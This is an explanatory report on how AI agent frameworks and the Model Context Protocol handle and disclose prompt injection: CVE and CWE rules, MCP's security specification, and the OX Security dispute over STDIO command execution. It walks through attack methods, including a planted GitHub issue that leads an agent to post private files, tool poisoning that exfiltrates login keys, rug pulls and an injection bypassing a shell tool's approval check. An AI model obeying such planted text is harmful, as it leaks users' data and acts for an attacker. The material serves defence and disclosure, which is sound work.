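# How open-source AI agent tools document and disclose prompt injection risks

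## Prompt injection and the way software flaws are reported

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search the web, edit a file or send a message. Developers often build agents on an agent framework, a software library or runtime that passes text and requests between the model and its tools. Many of these frameworks are open source. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it matters more in agents than in chatbots because agents can act on what they read.

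Open-source projects have a routine for handling security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the maintainers (the people or organisation who accept changes to a project and release it), the maintainers repair the code, and a public notice then lists the versions users should replace. This routine suits mistakes in code but only partly fits prompt injection, so a researcher and a maintainer can watch the same attack succeed and disagree about whether there is a flaw to report.

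### How an agent reads and acts

The Frontier Model Forum, in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition, but different designs have much the same parts. A model receives a context, one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of the work so far. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding program to run a function with arguments the model supplies. That program, which the Forum calls the harness, runs the function, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model for the next step. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws the same arrangement as an execution loop, with function calls linking it to outside code, data and people.

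The maintainer of a public project on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, might use an agent to summarise the project's issues, which are posts that report bugs or request changes and can be written by strangers. The maintainer gives the agent a token, a credential that lets a program act in the maintainer's name, with permission to write as well as read so that the agent can also label issues. The token also gives access to the maintainer's private repositories. When the maintainer asks for a summary, the model produces a tool call to fetch the new issues, and the program fetches them and adds their text to the context. In one issue, a stranger has written a paragraph asking the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. If the model complies, it produces one tool call to read the file and another to post it. GitHub's servers carry out both calls because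 they have the correct form and a valid token.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text sits in something the agent retrieves, such as an issue, a web page or an email. In direct prompt injection a user types the hostile text into the system. (Attackers can also hide it in the description of a tool, which researchers call tool poisoning.)

In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the server runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that nothing in the data can run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts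 the next one. If a maintainer asks it to summarise a paragraph written by a stranger, the request and the paragraph arrive in the same sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks one as an instruction and the other as material to summarise.

Developers can label outside text as data, train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything that arrives later, or add detectors. These measures make attacks harder, but David C objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, so there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. On that view, an agent should have no more power than the party whose text it is reading, so the agent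 that reads strangers' issues would lose its write token.

The argument is about models and does not rule out safer systems around them. The Forum points to CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that an interpreter outside the model can enforce rules about what untrusted data may do. The model is still as susceptible as before, but the protection comes from code outside the model. Vulnerability reporting handles such code well because people can inspect it, repair it and assign identifiers to its flaws.

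### From a private report to an alert

Suppose a researcher finds an ordinary software flaw in an open-source library for unpacking archives. The library can write files outside the folder the user chose, so a hostile archive could overwrite something important. The researcher first looks for the project's security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md, where the maintainers state how to report flaws and which reports they accept.

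Researchers are expected to follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. In *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, GitHub asks researchers not to publish before a fixed version exists, but it accepts publication when maintainers ask for too long a delay or don't respond. Governments also promote the practice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued the guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and foreign partners, including Japanese and Dutch agencies.

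On GitHub, maintainers can turn on private vulnerability reporting, which gives researchers a confidential form for reporting flaws. According to GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository*, the default form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw is real) and a description of the flaw's impact. Maintainers can also require researchers to pick a category of weakness.

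The maintainers then triage the report, checking it and deciding whether it describes a security problem. According to GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*, they can accept the report as a draft advisory, ask for more information, or close it, where possible with a comment explaining why they see no risk. The decision is easy for the archive library, since nobody expects unpacking one file to overwrite another. It is harder when the researcher and maintainer disagree about where the system's trust boundary is, the line across which the software must check another party's input or authority. In July 2026, participants at a forum on AI-assisted discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), which oversees the public numbering of known vulnerabilities, complained of reports that ignore a product's trust model.

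The maintainers write the fix in a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the repository. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* explains that the work is kept private because an attacker who spots a fix in public code can exploit the flaw before users have updated. The maintainers then complete a security advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the fix and the affected versions (for example, everything before 2.4.1 if that is the fixed version).

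Maintainers can also request a CVE ID, which scanners and security teams use to track a publicly known vulnerability. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign one. GitHub is a CNA and usually reviews requests within 72 hours, according to its *Repository security advisories*. If the flaw qualifies, GitHub reserves an ID and publishes the CVE record once the advisory is public. GitHub cannot assign an ID for a project that another CNA covers.

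Many advisories also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. To compute it, someone rates how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw (whether the attack works over a network or only on the machine itself, and whether it requires an account or a user's help) and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability would suffer. A formula turns these ratings into the score. A high score does not mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw. GitHub recommends the CVSS calculator to maintainers as a structured way to judge urgency.

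The last step happens in the projects that use the flawed software. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* describes a scanner that compares a project's packages with GitHub's database of advisories and warns the owner when one matches. Only advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed trigger alerts. For the comparison to work, an advisory needs a package name and a range of versions. The alert is most useful when there is a safe version to install. GitHub cautions that if maintainers publish an advisory without one, Dependabot will warn their users but have no update to offer them.

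### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of "one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second part of the definition is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The archive library meets both parts. For agents, the second part causes more argument because it depends on what a project has promised, and an "implicit" policy can include promises that nobody wrote down.

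CNAs have a good deal of freedom in applying this. The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. That CNA is often the product's supplier, so a company may decide whether its own agent tool has a vulnerability. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines to assign an ID or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID. Anyone may dispute a decision. A CNA that cannot reach a clear view after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning an ID.

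The rules use MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how binding each provision is, and several that bear on agents are only SHOULD or MAY. One firm requirement is that a CNA must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. A CNA should also assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This will exclude many reports of text that gets past a prompt injection filter. When the problem is in a specification that many products share, each vulnerable implementation gets its own ID if the specification can be used securely, and a single ID covers them all if it can't.

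The most detailed guidance concerns default settings. A CNA should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, particularly when they behave in surprising or poorly documented ways or allow direct exploitation. It may decline when a default is consistently well documented and widely known, and it should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user made to the defaults. Maintainers' documentation can therefore affect whether a researcher's report results in a CVE ID. A clear warning about a dangerous default is a reason not to assign one, but it doesn't rule one out, because the provision on direct exploitation still applies.

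A CVE ID identifies a particular flaw, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists kinds of mistake. *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", has been the entry for prompt injection since November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions.

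MITRE files this weakness under command injection, a comparison David C warns against, and rates cleaning user input as a highly effective defence. Cleaning works in MITRE's example because valid input is a pair of weakness identifiers, and a simple pattern check rejects everything else. But a GitHub issue is free prose, and no pattern separates an honest bug report from a hostile one. David C's caution is therefore the better guide for agents that read such material.

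MITRE also notes that indirect injection may belong in another category if the underlying mistake was building prompts from third-party sources that should not have been trusted. CNAs still use CWE-1427 for such cases. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page, in a public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. The record gives three ranges of affected versions and a fixed release for each.

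### Where prompt injection fits badly

To report the issue-summarising agent in the way that worked for the archive library, the researcher must name an affected product on the form. There are at least two candidates: the model that followed the stranger's paragraph and the framework that carried out its calls. NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues that CVE IDs do not suit models because most attacks on them exploit expected behaviour, though it makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models. A CVE Program working group expressed a similar view when it brought a draft playbook on AI flaws to the CVE Board (2025), stressing that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

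That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the model can still matter. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in Kiro Web, a coding service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), that let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's hosted environment. The record ties the flaw to agents running specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next. AWS repaired the service itself and told customers they did not need to do anything. The record identifies the affected version of Kiro Web by date (before 30 October 2026) instead of by release number.

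The version field is even harder to fill in for the summarising agent. If David C is right, no release of the model removes the susceptibility, so an advisory against the framework would have to cover every past and future version without offering a fix. The CVE rules permit such a record, but scanners would then indefinitely flag every project that uses the framework, and the owners would probably learn to ignore the warning. The record also needs the model's version. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems for AI flaws by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), AI developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version and the channel through which the reporter accessed it. Most of the twelve systems in the study collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

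A proof of concept for prompt injection is also harder to reproduce. A hostile archive overwrites the file every time, but a planted paragraph may work on one run and fail on the next, because a model's output varies even when the input does not. MITRE therefore advises developers to run the same test several times, and to test again whenever they adopt a new model or someone updates the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A maintainer who tries the demonstration once and sees a harmless summary has learned little. If the attack fails repeatedly after a code change, that does not prove the change fixed the flaw, since the model may have changed in the meantime.

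Finally, severity depends on deployment choices that the framework's maintainers never see. MITRE calls the consequences of CWE-1427 "entirely contextual" because the same weakness can produce an offensive sentence in one product and run an attacker's code in another. The Forum says the same injection does little in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions but could leak data from one with broad access to files and stored credentials. It also cites a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The summarising agent has all three, two of them because the maintainer gave it a broad token. Anyone scoring the framework has to assume some deployment, so a researcher and a maintainer can make different plausible assumptions and reach very different scores.

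### Three faults that look alike from outside

Distinguishing between three faults makes much of the disagreement easier to follow. Any of them can contribute to the same attack, and they look identical to a user who finds a private file in a public comment.

| Fault | In the issue-summarising agent | Who can change it | The remedy for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A susceptible model | The model follows the stranger's paragraph | The model's developer, in part | Assume it will happen and limit what the agent can do |
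| A defect in framework code that injected text can reach | The framework should ask a person before posting, but an argument from the model skips the question | The framework's maintainers | Install the fixed version |
| An unsafe deployment | The token opens private repositories, which summarising public issues does not require | Whoever set up the agent | Issue a narrower token |

Defects in framework code are the kind that ordinary disclosure handles well. In August 2026 Amazon published CVE-2026-18733, which GCVE lists, for Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for agents. Its shell tool, which runs operating-system commands, was supposed to get a person's approval before running anything, but injected text could lead the model to supply an argument that bypassed this check. Amazon advised users to upgrade to version 0.8.0. The upgrade addresses the bypass but doesn't make a model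 any better at resisting planted text. Amazon could still name a product, a range of versions and a fix, which is all an advisory requires. GitLab could do the same in October 2026 with CVE-2026-96893, also in GCVE's database. Its software built the context for its AI agent in a way that could let one user's text cause commands that GitLab attributed to another user.

Amazon and GitLab both filed their flaws under CWE-1427, which is also the category for CVE-2024-3303, so the category alone does not show which fault a record concerns. Readers need the description, and sometimes the code change, to learn whether a fix repaired a check on the model's actions or only made the model somewhat harder to fool.

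The best evidence that unsafe deployment is a separate fault comes from Unit 42, whose researchers built the same investment assistant on two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. They ran nine attacks on each version, including the theft of credentials from a folder that a developer had mistakenly exposed to the agent's code interpreter and the theft of a user's conversation history through a malicious web page. The researchers attributed the results to insecure design, misconfiguration, unsafe tools and the models' limited resistance to injection, and stated that neither framework was itself vulnerable.

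The experiment supports that conclusion for these nine attacks on this one application. It did not include an audit of either framework's code, so it cannot rule out defects that injected text could reach.

The line between deployment and framework is not always clear either. One of Unit 42's attacks used the assistant's web reader, a ready-made CrewAI tool, to fetch pages from a private server on the internal network, because nothing restricted where the reader could go. Unit 42 treats this as the responsibility of the developer who builds the assistant, but a researcher could equally ask whether a web reader should have such a restriction by default. CVE Program guidance advises against assigning an ID when untrusted input can reach only unsupported installations. That exception would be hard to apply to a tool that ordinarily reads the open web, so the decision to assign an ID would depend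 on the rules about defaults and on what the tool's documentation had told developers to expect.

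## How the Model Context Protocol documents its risks

Amazon and GitLab each fixed a fault in code they controlled. Responsibility is harder to assign when many companies build to a shared standard, because the people who write the standard do not control the products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and people from several companies now maintain it. When the maintainers released a new version in July, they reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

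The maintainers warn about hostile servers in several documents, but most of the protection they describe depends on applications that other people write.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It assembles the model's context, applies security policies and handles the user's decisions about what to allow. Each client runs inside the host and manages the connection to one server. The server provides the tools and can be a program on the user's machine or a remote service. Under the STDIO transport, the client starts the server as a local process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Remote servers communicate over HTTP.

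The issue-summarising agent could get its GitHub tools this way. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a list with an entry for each. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. For example, a weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for a location". The host puts these entries into the model's context so that the model can request the tools, and the client forwards the model's tool calls to the server.

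An MCP server's operator writes the descriptions of its tools, and the model reads them before it uses any tool. The model may follow an instruction in a description just as it may follow one in an issue filed by a stranger.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs, a Swiss AI security company, demonstrated the problem in April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. Its example tool appeared to add two numbers, but the tool's description also told the model to read private files on the user's machine, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. A user who asked for a sum received the correct answer while the files went to the server's operator. The coding assistant in the demonstration asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation dialogue did not show the whole argument.

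Later that month the security company Trail of Bits pointed out that the attack takes effect before many safeguards do, and called it "line jumping". These safeguards ask for the user's approval when the model tries to run a tool, but by then a hostile tool description has already influenced the model. The description can steer the model's use of tools from other servers even if nobody calls the tool it describes. Approval can still stop the resulting harmful call if the user sees enough of it to recognise that it is harmful.

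In an attack that researchers call a rug pull, a server shows the user a harmless description at approval and later replaces it with a hostile one. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, include rug pulls among the MCP attacks they illustrate.

Under MCP, a server that supports notifications for changes to its tool list SHOULD send them to clients that have requested them. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a study of how SDKs implement the protocol's rules, reports that the Python SDK left this clause out. A client built on that SDK would accept an altered tool description and place it in the model's context without alerting anyone.

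Filling this gap in the SDK would not stop a malicious server, because the server sends the notification and an attacker can leave it out. A client is better protected if it keeps a copy of the description the user approved and compares each new one against it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a design for a checkpoint on MCP traffic, specifies such a check, which compares tool schemas with a stored baseline and grades the severity of any change.

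### What the specification requires

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) cautions on its front page that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". It says hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. Descriptions of a tool's behaviour, "such as annotations", should count as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A July 2026 draft of the front page has the same wording.

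The specification's front page puts its demands for consent in lower case, which makes them weaker than they look. The specification follows a common convention for internet standards in which words such as MUST and SHOULD have their formal meaning only in capitals. The capitalised rules for tools are on the *Tools* page, and the table combines them with the front page's demands.

| Duty | Who has it | Wording |
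|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Server | MUST |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Keep a person in the loop who can deny tool calls | Unspecified | SHOULD |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server | Client | SHOULD |
| Validate results before passing them to the model | Client | SHOULD |
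| Obtain explicit consent before invoking a tool | Host | "must", lower case |
| Treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Unspecified | "should", lower case |

MCP's capitalised rules include normative security requirements, although Mohiuddin writes in a June 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, that MCP has none. The rules give little help against tool poisoning, because the attacker controls the server and will ignore the duties placed on it. That leaves the host and its client to protect the user, but most of their duties are recommendations. One recommendation is to show a tool's inputs before the call, which could have exposed the theft in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

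The one firm rule for clients covers annotations, which are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Tool poisoning uses the tool's description, which is a separate field. The front page's broader phrase could include descriptions, but it has no formal force. A researcher who reports a client for passing a description from an unknown source straight to the model can therefore cite a warning, but not a violation of a MUST.

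It is also unclear how a client would distrust a tool's description. A client can ignore a read-only label and ask the user for confirmation anyway, but it cannot ignore the description, because the model needs it to choose between tools. The client could show the description to the user, scan it for suspicious instructions, or refuse the tool, but the rule on annotations requires none of these.

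Both warnings also make an exception for trusted servers. In a March post on annotations, the protocol's maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat any installed server as trusted (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In those clients, the exception covers a poisoned server as soon as a user installs it.

### A best-practices page mostly about authorisation

A developer looking for more advice would probably turn to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. An earlier version of that page has eight sections on attacks. Five concern authorisation, which is how a user lets one program act for them at another service. These cover intermediary servers that skip a user's consent, servers that accept tokens issued for a different service, clients that fetch internal network addresses during authorisation, malicious authorisation links, and tokens with needlessly broad permissions.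 The other three cover hijacked sessions, malicious servers on the user's machine, and proxies that start local servers.

The page describes prompt injection only as a variant of session hijacking. An attacker who has obtained a session's identifier sends a hostile event to one server, which puts it in a queue. A second server collects the event and delivers it to the victim's client, which acts on it. The maintainers recommend checking every request and tying session identifiers to particular users. These measures would keep the attacker out of the victim's session but would not address hostile text from the server the user meant to connect to. The page does not cover tool poisoning.

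The emphasis is deliberate, since the maintainers present the page as a companion to their authorisation specification and address it first to developers who implement authorisation. Still, its title suggests a broader scope, and its use of the term "confused deputy" can mislead. In the opening section, the term means a server that an attacker tricks into passing on an authorisation code without the user's consent. David C uses it for the model itself, and limits on authorisation codes would not make the model harder to fool.

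The page has useful advice on local servers. If a client lets users install one with a single click, it MUST first show the exact command it will run and get the user's approval. It SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. These measures limit what a malicious server can do through its own code, but they don't prevent its tool descriptions from influencing a model that has access to other tools.

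On 28 July 2026 the maintainers published the next version of the specification. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) concerns prompt injection or the trustworthiness of tool descriptions. The protocol no longer has sessions, and every request carries the information the server needs to interpret it. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now issues a handle that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Stricter authorisation rules require the client to check the identity of the authorisation server that issued a response, if the response includes it, and forbid the client from reusing credentials with a different authorisation server.

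The security company Akamai notes that removing sessions from the protocol also removed the session-hijacking attack. The current *Security Best Practices* replaces the section on session hijacking, including its account of prompt injection through a hijacked session, with one on stolen or guessed handles. The protocol cannot remove tool descriptions to stop the attacks that exploit them, because a model needs the descriptions to choose between tools.

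Akamai also sees new opportunities for abuse, including phishing through the interactive interfaces that servers can now supply. Servers declare the templates for these interfaces in advance so that hosts can review them before anything runs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the revision transfers critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. That is true of sessions, whose protection now depends on how each server handles its own state. The revision transferred little responsibility for tool poisoning, because hosts were already responsible for guarding against it.

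### Why the designers leave enforcement to hosts

The maintainers acknowledge on the front page that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A protocol only defines the messages that programs exchange, so it cannot establish whether a host displayed a consent dialogue or whether the user understood it.

The Model Context Protocol designers deliberately gave the complicated work to hosts because they wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build". They also wanted to keep each server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. The host is therefore the only component that can see everything the agent has read and every tool it can use.

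A tool's danger depends on what else is available to the agent. In their post on annotations, the maintainers describe an attack that combined a hostile calendar entry, a server that read the calendar and a tool that ran code. The calendar server alone could not have caused the same damage. A host could detect that the agent had read outside text and require approval for anything that might send data out, but no individual server has enough information to do that.

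When someone first proposed labeling tools with annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data to use network controls or a sandbox.

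Another reason may be the Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles*, which the core maintainers cite when they accept or reject proposals. One principle, "capability over compensation", cautions against adding permanent features to work around temporary weaknesses in models, because the complexity remains after the weakness fades. The maintainers do not name prompt injection as one of these weaknesses. If they did, they would have to answer David C's argument that it may never be completely fixed. The principle is sensible when a model chooses tools badly, but much less so for a weakness that might be permanent.

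*Compatibility at a Cost* argues more directly that MCP's designers left gaps in enforcement that attackers can exploit, because they made many rules optional so that different products could adopt the protocol easily. This is persuasive for rules that apply to clients, since making them mandatory could protect users from an attacker who runs a server. Mandatory rules for servers would not restrain that attacker.

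Existing products also suggest that hosts are not yet doing everything the design leaves to them. According to the maintainers' March post, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts. Clients also varied in how strictly they followed the protocol's defaults, which assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and relied on sandboxes instead. Contributors from GitHub and OpenAI had proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which could help a host spot dangerous combinations, but a Model Context Protocol page from May still listed the proposal as a draft.

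The US National Security Agency would spread the responsibility more widely. Its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) lists risks such as agents calling new tools at runtime and one agent assuming that another's output is valid. The agency argues that these risks cannot be handled separately with patches at an interface or endpoint, and that the work has to begin with the protocol's design and extend to long-term monitoring. The MCP maintainers would agree that several layers of defence are needed, but they differ from the agency on how much of the work belongs in the protocol.

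*Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, concentrates on what implementers can do. It separates familiar security threats that AI makes worse from new ones, and proposes defences for each of its twelve categories. One category covers failures to keep input apart from instructions, a distinction missing from most of the best-practices page. The paper predates the July revision, and a GitHub contributor, imolloy, lists the paper's advice on sessions among the parts to update in *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*. The July changes give no reason to revise the category on input and instructions.

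Warnings have some value even when nobody can enforce them. Makers of hosts can use them to decide what to build, and companies that buy those hosts can ask about them. They help users less, because users see the host's dialogue and probably never read the specification.

The protocol's maintainers can also influence disclosure, because the CVE rules are more lenient about well-documented defaults. The more clearly the maintainers warn that servers may be hostile, the easier it becomes for a host's developer to describe a successful poisoning attack as expected behaviour. A firm requirement would have the opposite effect. If the specification required clients to ask for the user's approval again whenever a tool's description changed, the maintainers still could not enforce this, but a researcher could show that a particular client had failed to ask. An advisory could then name the client,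 the affected versions and a fix.

Companies that build servers also limit which risks they take responsibility for. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers the server for Vault, its product for storing passwords and other secrets. It warns users about rug pulls and about malicious servers that override a trusted server's tools, but excludes the inherent vulnerabilities of AI models from its threat model. That is reasonable for a company that supplies neither the model nor the host, but a user whose agent has obeyed a poisoned description will have to report the problem to someone else.

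### Which reports the project accepts

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the MCP specification and official SDKs. It lists protocol-level vulnerabilities, ways around authentication or authorisation, implementation bugs "such as injection or memory-safety issues", sandbox escapes, session hijacking, leaked tokens, and access to another customer's data. Researchers who think they have found one can use GitHub's private reporting form, which the project has enabled for the specification and every official SDK.

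The policy page lists "injection" beside memory safety as an example of an implementation bug, so the word probably means hostile input that an SDK mistakenly runs as code. The page doesn't mention prompt injection or tool poisoning. It refers researchers to the SECURITY.md file in the specification's repository for the full trust model and the complete list of behaviours that the maintainers consider intentional. Behaviours on that list are not eligible as vulnerabilities, so researchers should check the file before reporting tool poisoning.

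Even without such a list, a report about a poisoned description would be hard to make. The attacker's server is not an official SDK, and the host that trusted it usually isn't either, so the researcher would have to argue that the specification itself is defective. But a host that displays descriptions, checks them for changes and restricts its tools would be good evidence that developers can use the specification securely. Under the CVE rules, CVE IDs would then go to the individual hosts that lack adequate protection, and their developers would receive the reports.

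The policy works better for mistakes in SDK code. The same flaw often affects several SDKs because they share design patterns or follow the same part of the specification. Maintainers who receive a report check whether other official SDKs are affected and coordinate with their maintainers to release fixes and advisories together. Otherwise, attackers could use the first advisory to exploit SDKs that had not yet published a fix. Users of an SDK whose fix is ready early may therefore have to wait for the others. If the cause turns out to be the specification, the specification's maintainers join the discussion. GitHub assigns the CVE IDs.

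In the policy for the repository of example servers, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the servers as educational material unsuited to production and exclude them from vulnerability reporting. This warns developers not to deploy the servers unchanged, but the policy provides no private channel for a researcher to report a dangerous mistake that other people may have copied. Such a flaw may still qualify for a CVE ID, since the CVE rules provide a way to challenge a supplier's refusal.

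Questions that don't belong to a single repository go to the Security Interest Group, which anyone can join. According to its Model Context Protocol charter, the group examines new threats, helps researchers reach the right maintainer and maintains the best-practices page. It also covers tools that change after approval. The charter leaves open whether such a change is a versioning issue, a reason to ask the user for approval again, or a security event. The answer will affect how the project handles rug pulls (malicious changes to approved tools), because only a security event would clearly call for a security response.

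The policy is most explicit about the STDIO transport. The client starts the server as a local process, and both may run with the same privileges. A malicious server can therefore already run any code on the user's machine, and a malicious client controls the server it started. The maintainers conclude that the SDK does not defend either side against the other, and that the transport "is not a sandbox". Reports in which one side can only crash, stall or exhaust the resources of the other are out of scope. A report remains in scope if an attacker can reach the same SDK code through a remote transport, or if the flaw allows an escape from a sandbox.

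This reasoning is sound when the server has the user's full privileges, since an attacker whose program can already read every file gains little by persuading a model to read one. It is weaker if the client follows the project's advice and runs the server in a sandbox, because the attacker could then reach outside the sandbox by influencing a model whose other tools work there. Under the policy, whoever deploys such a server is responsible for isolating it, but ordinary isolation does not stop a tool description from reaching the model. An attacker has still more to gain with a remote server, which has no access to the user's machine except through the agent. The STDIO argument also depends on the user having chosen to run the server's command, which is the central point of a dispute with the security company OX Security. The policy was edited after the company's report.

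## The dispute over command execution in MCP's local transport

In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs run any command named in an application's configuration. Anthropic had already replied that this behavior is intended. A client that uses the STDIO transport has to start a program, so it must be given a command to run.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls command execution in MCP's local transport a critical vulnerability in the protocol's design, because many applications let outsiders, or the model itself, write the configuration that names the program to run. Anthropic and several makers of agent software say each application is responsible for controlling who can name that program.

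### From a configuration field to a running program

OX's researchers began the work in November 2025. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, they found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add an MCP server by supplying a command and its arguments. The researchers instead supplied ordinary operating-system commands, which ran on the machine hosting the application. GPT Researcher returned an error because no MCP server had started, but the command had already run. The researchers first suspected the LangChain adapter that connects GPT Researcher to MCP, then traced the behaviour to the official SDK the adapter is built on.

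Cantina, another security company, reproduces the relevant code from the Python and TypeScript SDKs. Both SDKs take a program name, a list of arguments and a few optional settings, then start the program with the client's privileges. A normal configuration might name Python as the program and the file containing the server as an argument. The TypeScript SDK starts the program without a command shell, which is a standard precaution against attackers who hide an extra command inside an argument but doesn't help when the attacker chooses the program.

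OX also objects that the SDK runs the command before verifying that the program is an MCP server. This is hard to avoid because a client cannot exchange messages with a program that isn't running. A useful check would have to examine the command or who supplied it.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report and promotes its author's security tool. Anthropic replied that the reported behavior is how STDIO servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". About a week after the first report, Anthropic edited the security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially STDIO ones. The edit changed no code. OX made more than 30 disclosures to Anthropic and downstream projects. It told Anthropic that it intended to publish, received no objection, and published in mid-April.

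### What OX counted

OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads, up to 200,000 vulnerable servers and at least ten CVE IDs. None of these figures measures how many people attackers could have reached.

The figure of 150 million downloads appears to be a sum across three packages. Flyingpenguin reports 73 million downloads for the MCP Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a library for calling many different models) and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building MCP servers). LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the SDK, so a single installation can add to two of the totals. OX Security also describes the 150 million as downloads of the SDKs in Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, which doesn't match that breakdown. Downloads are also a poor guide to exposure, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly and an application is not open to this attack if its developer has fixed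 the command in advance.

OX found 7,374 servers on the public internet using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The 200,000 figure is its estimate of all vulnerable instances, about 27 times as many. OX's firmest evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. One was Letta AI, a service for building agents with memory. Letta's interface offered only remote MCP connections, but its server also accepted local ones from any logged-in user who altered the request.

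The CVE count is nearly right. OX Security lists ten products, but CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz, which leaves nine distinct IDs. OX marks three products as patched, one as carrying a warning and six only as "reported". Every product is an application or framework built on MCP, not an official SDK. That fits the CVE rule that each vulnerable implementation gets its own ID when developers can use the shared specification securely.

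*MCP Security*, documentation for the small client library llmist, describes CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in all four official SDKs, whereas OX assigns it to LiteLLM. A security team relying on llmist's description might wait for a new SDK instead of installing the LiteLLM patch that OX lists.

### Similar reports, different answers

The projects that received OX's reports differed in who could supply the command, and this explains much of the variation in their answers.

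| Product | Who could supply the command | Outcome by April 2026 |
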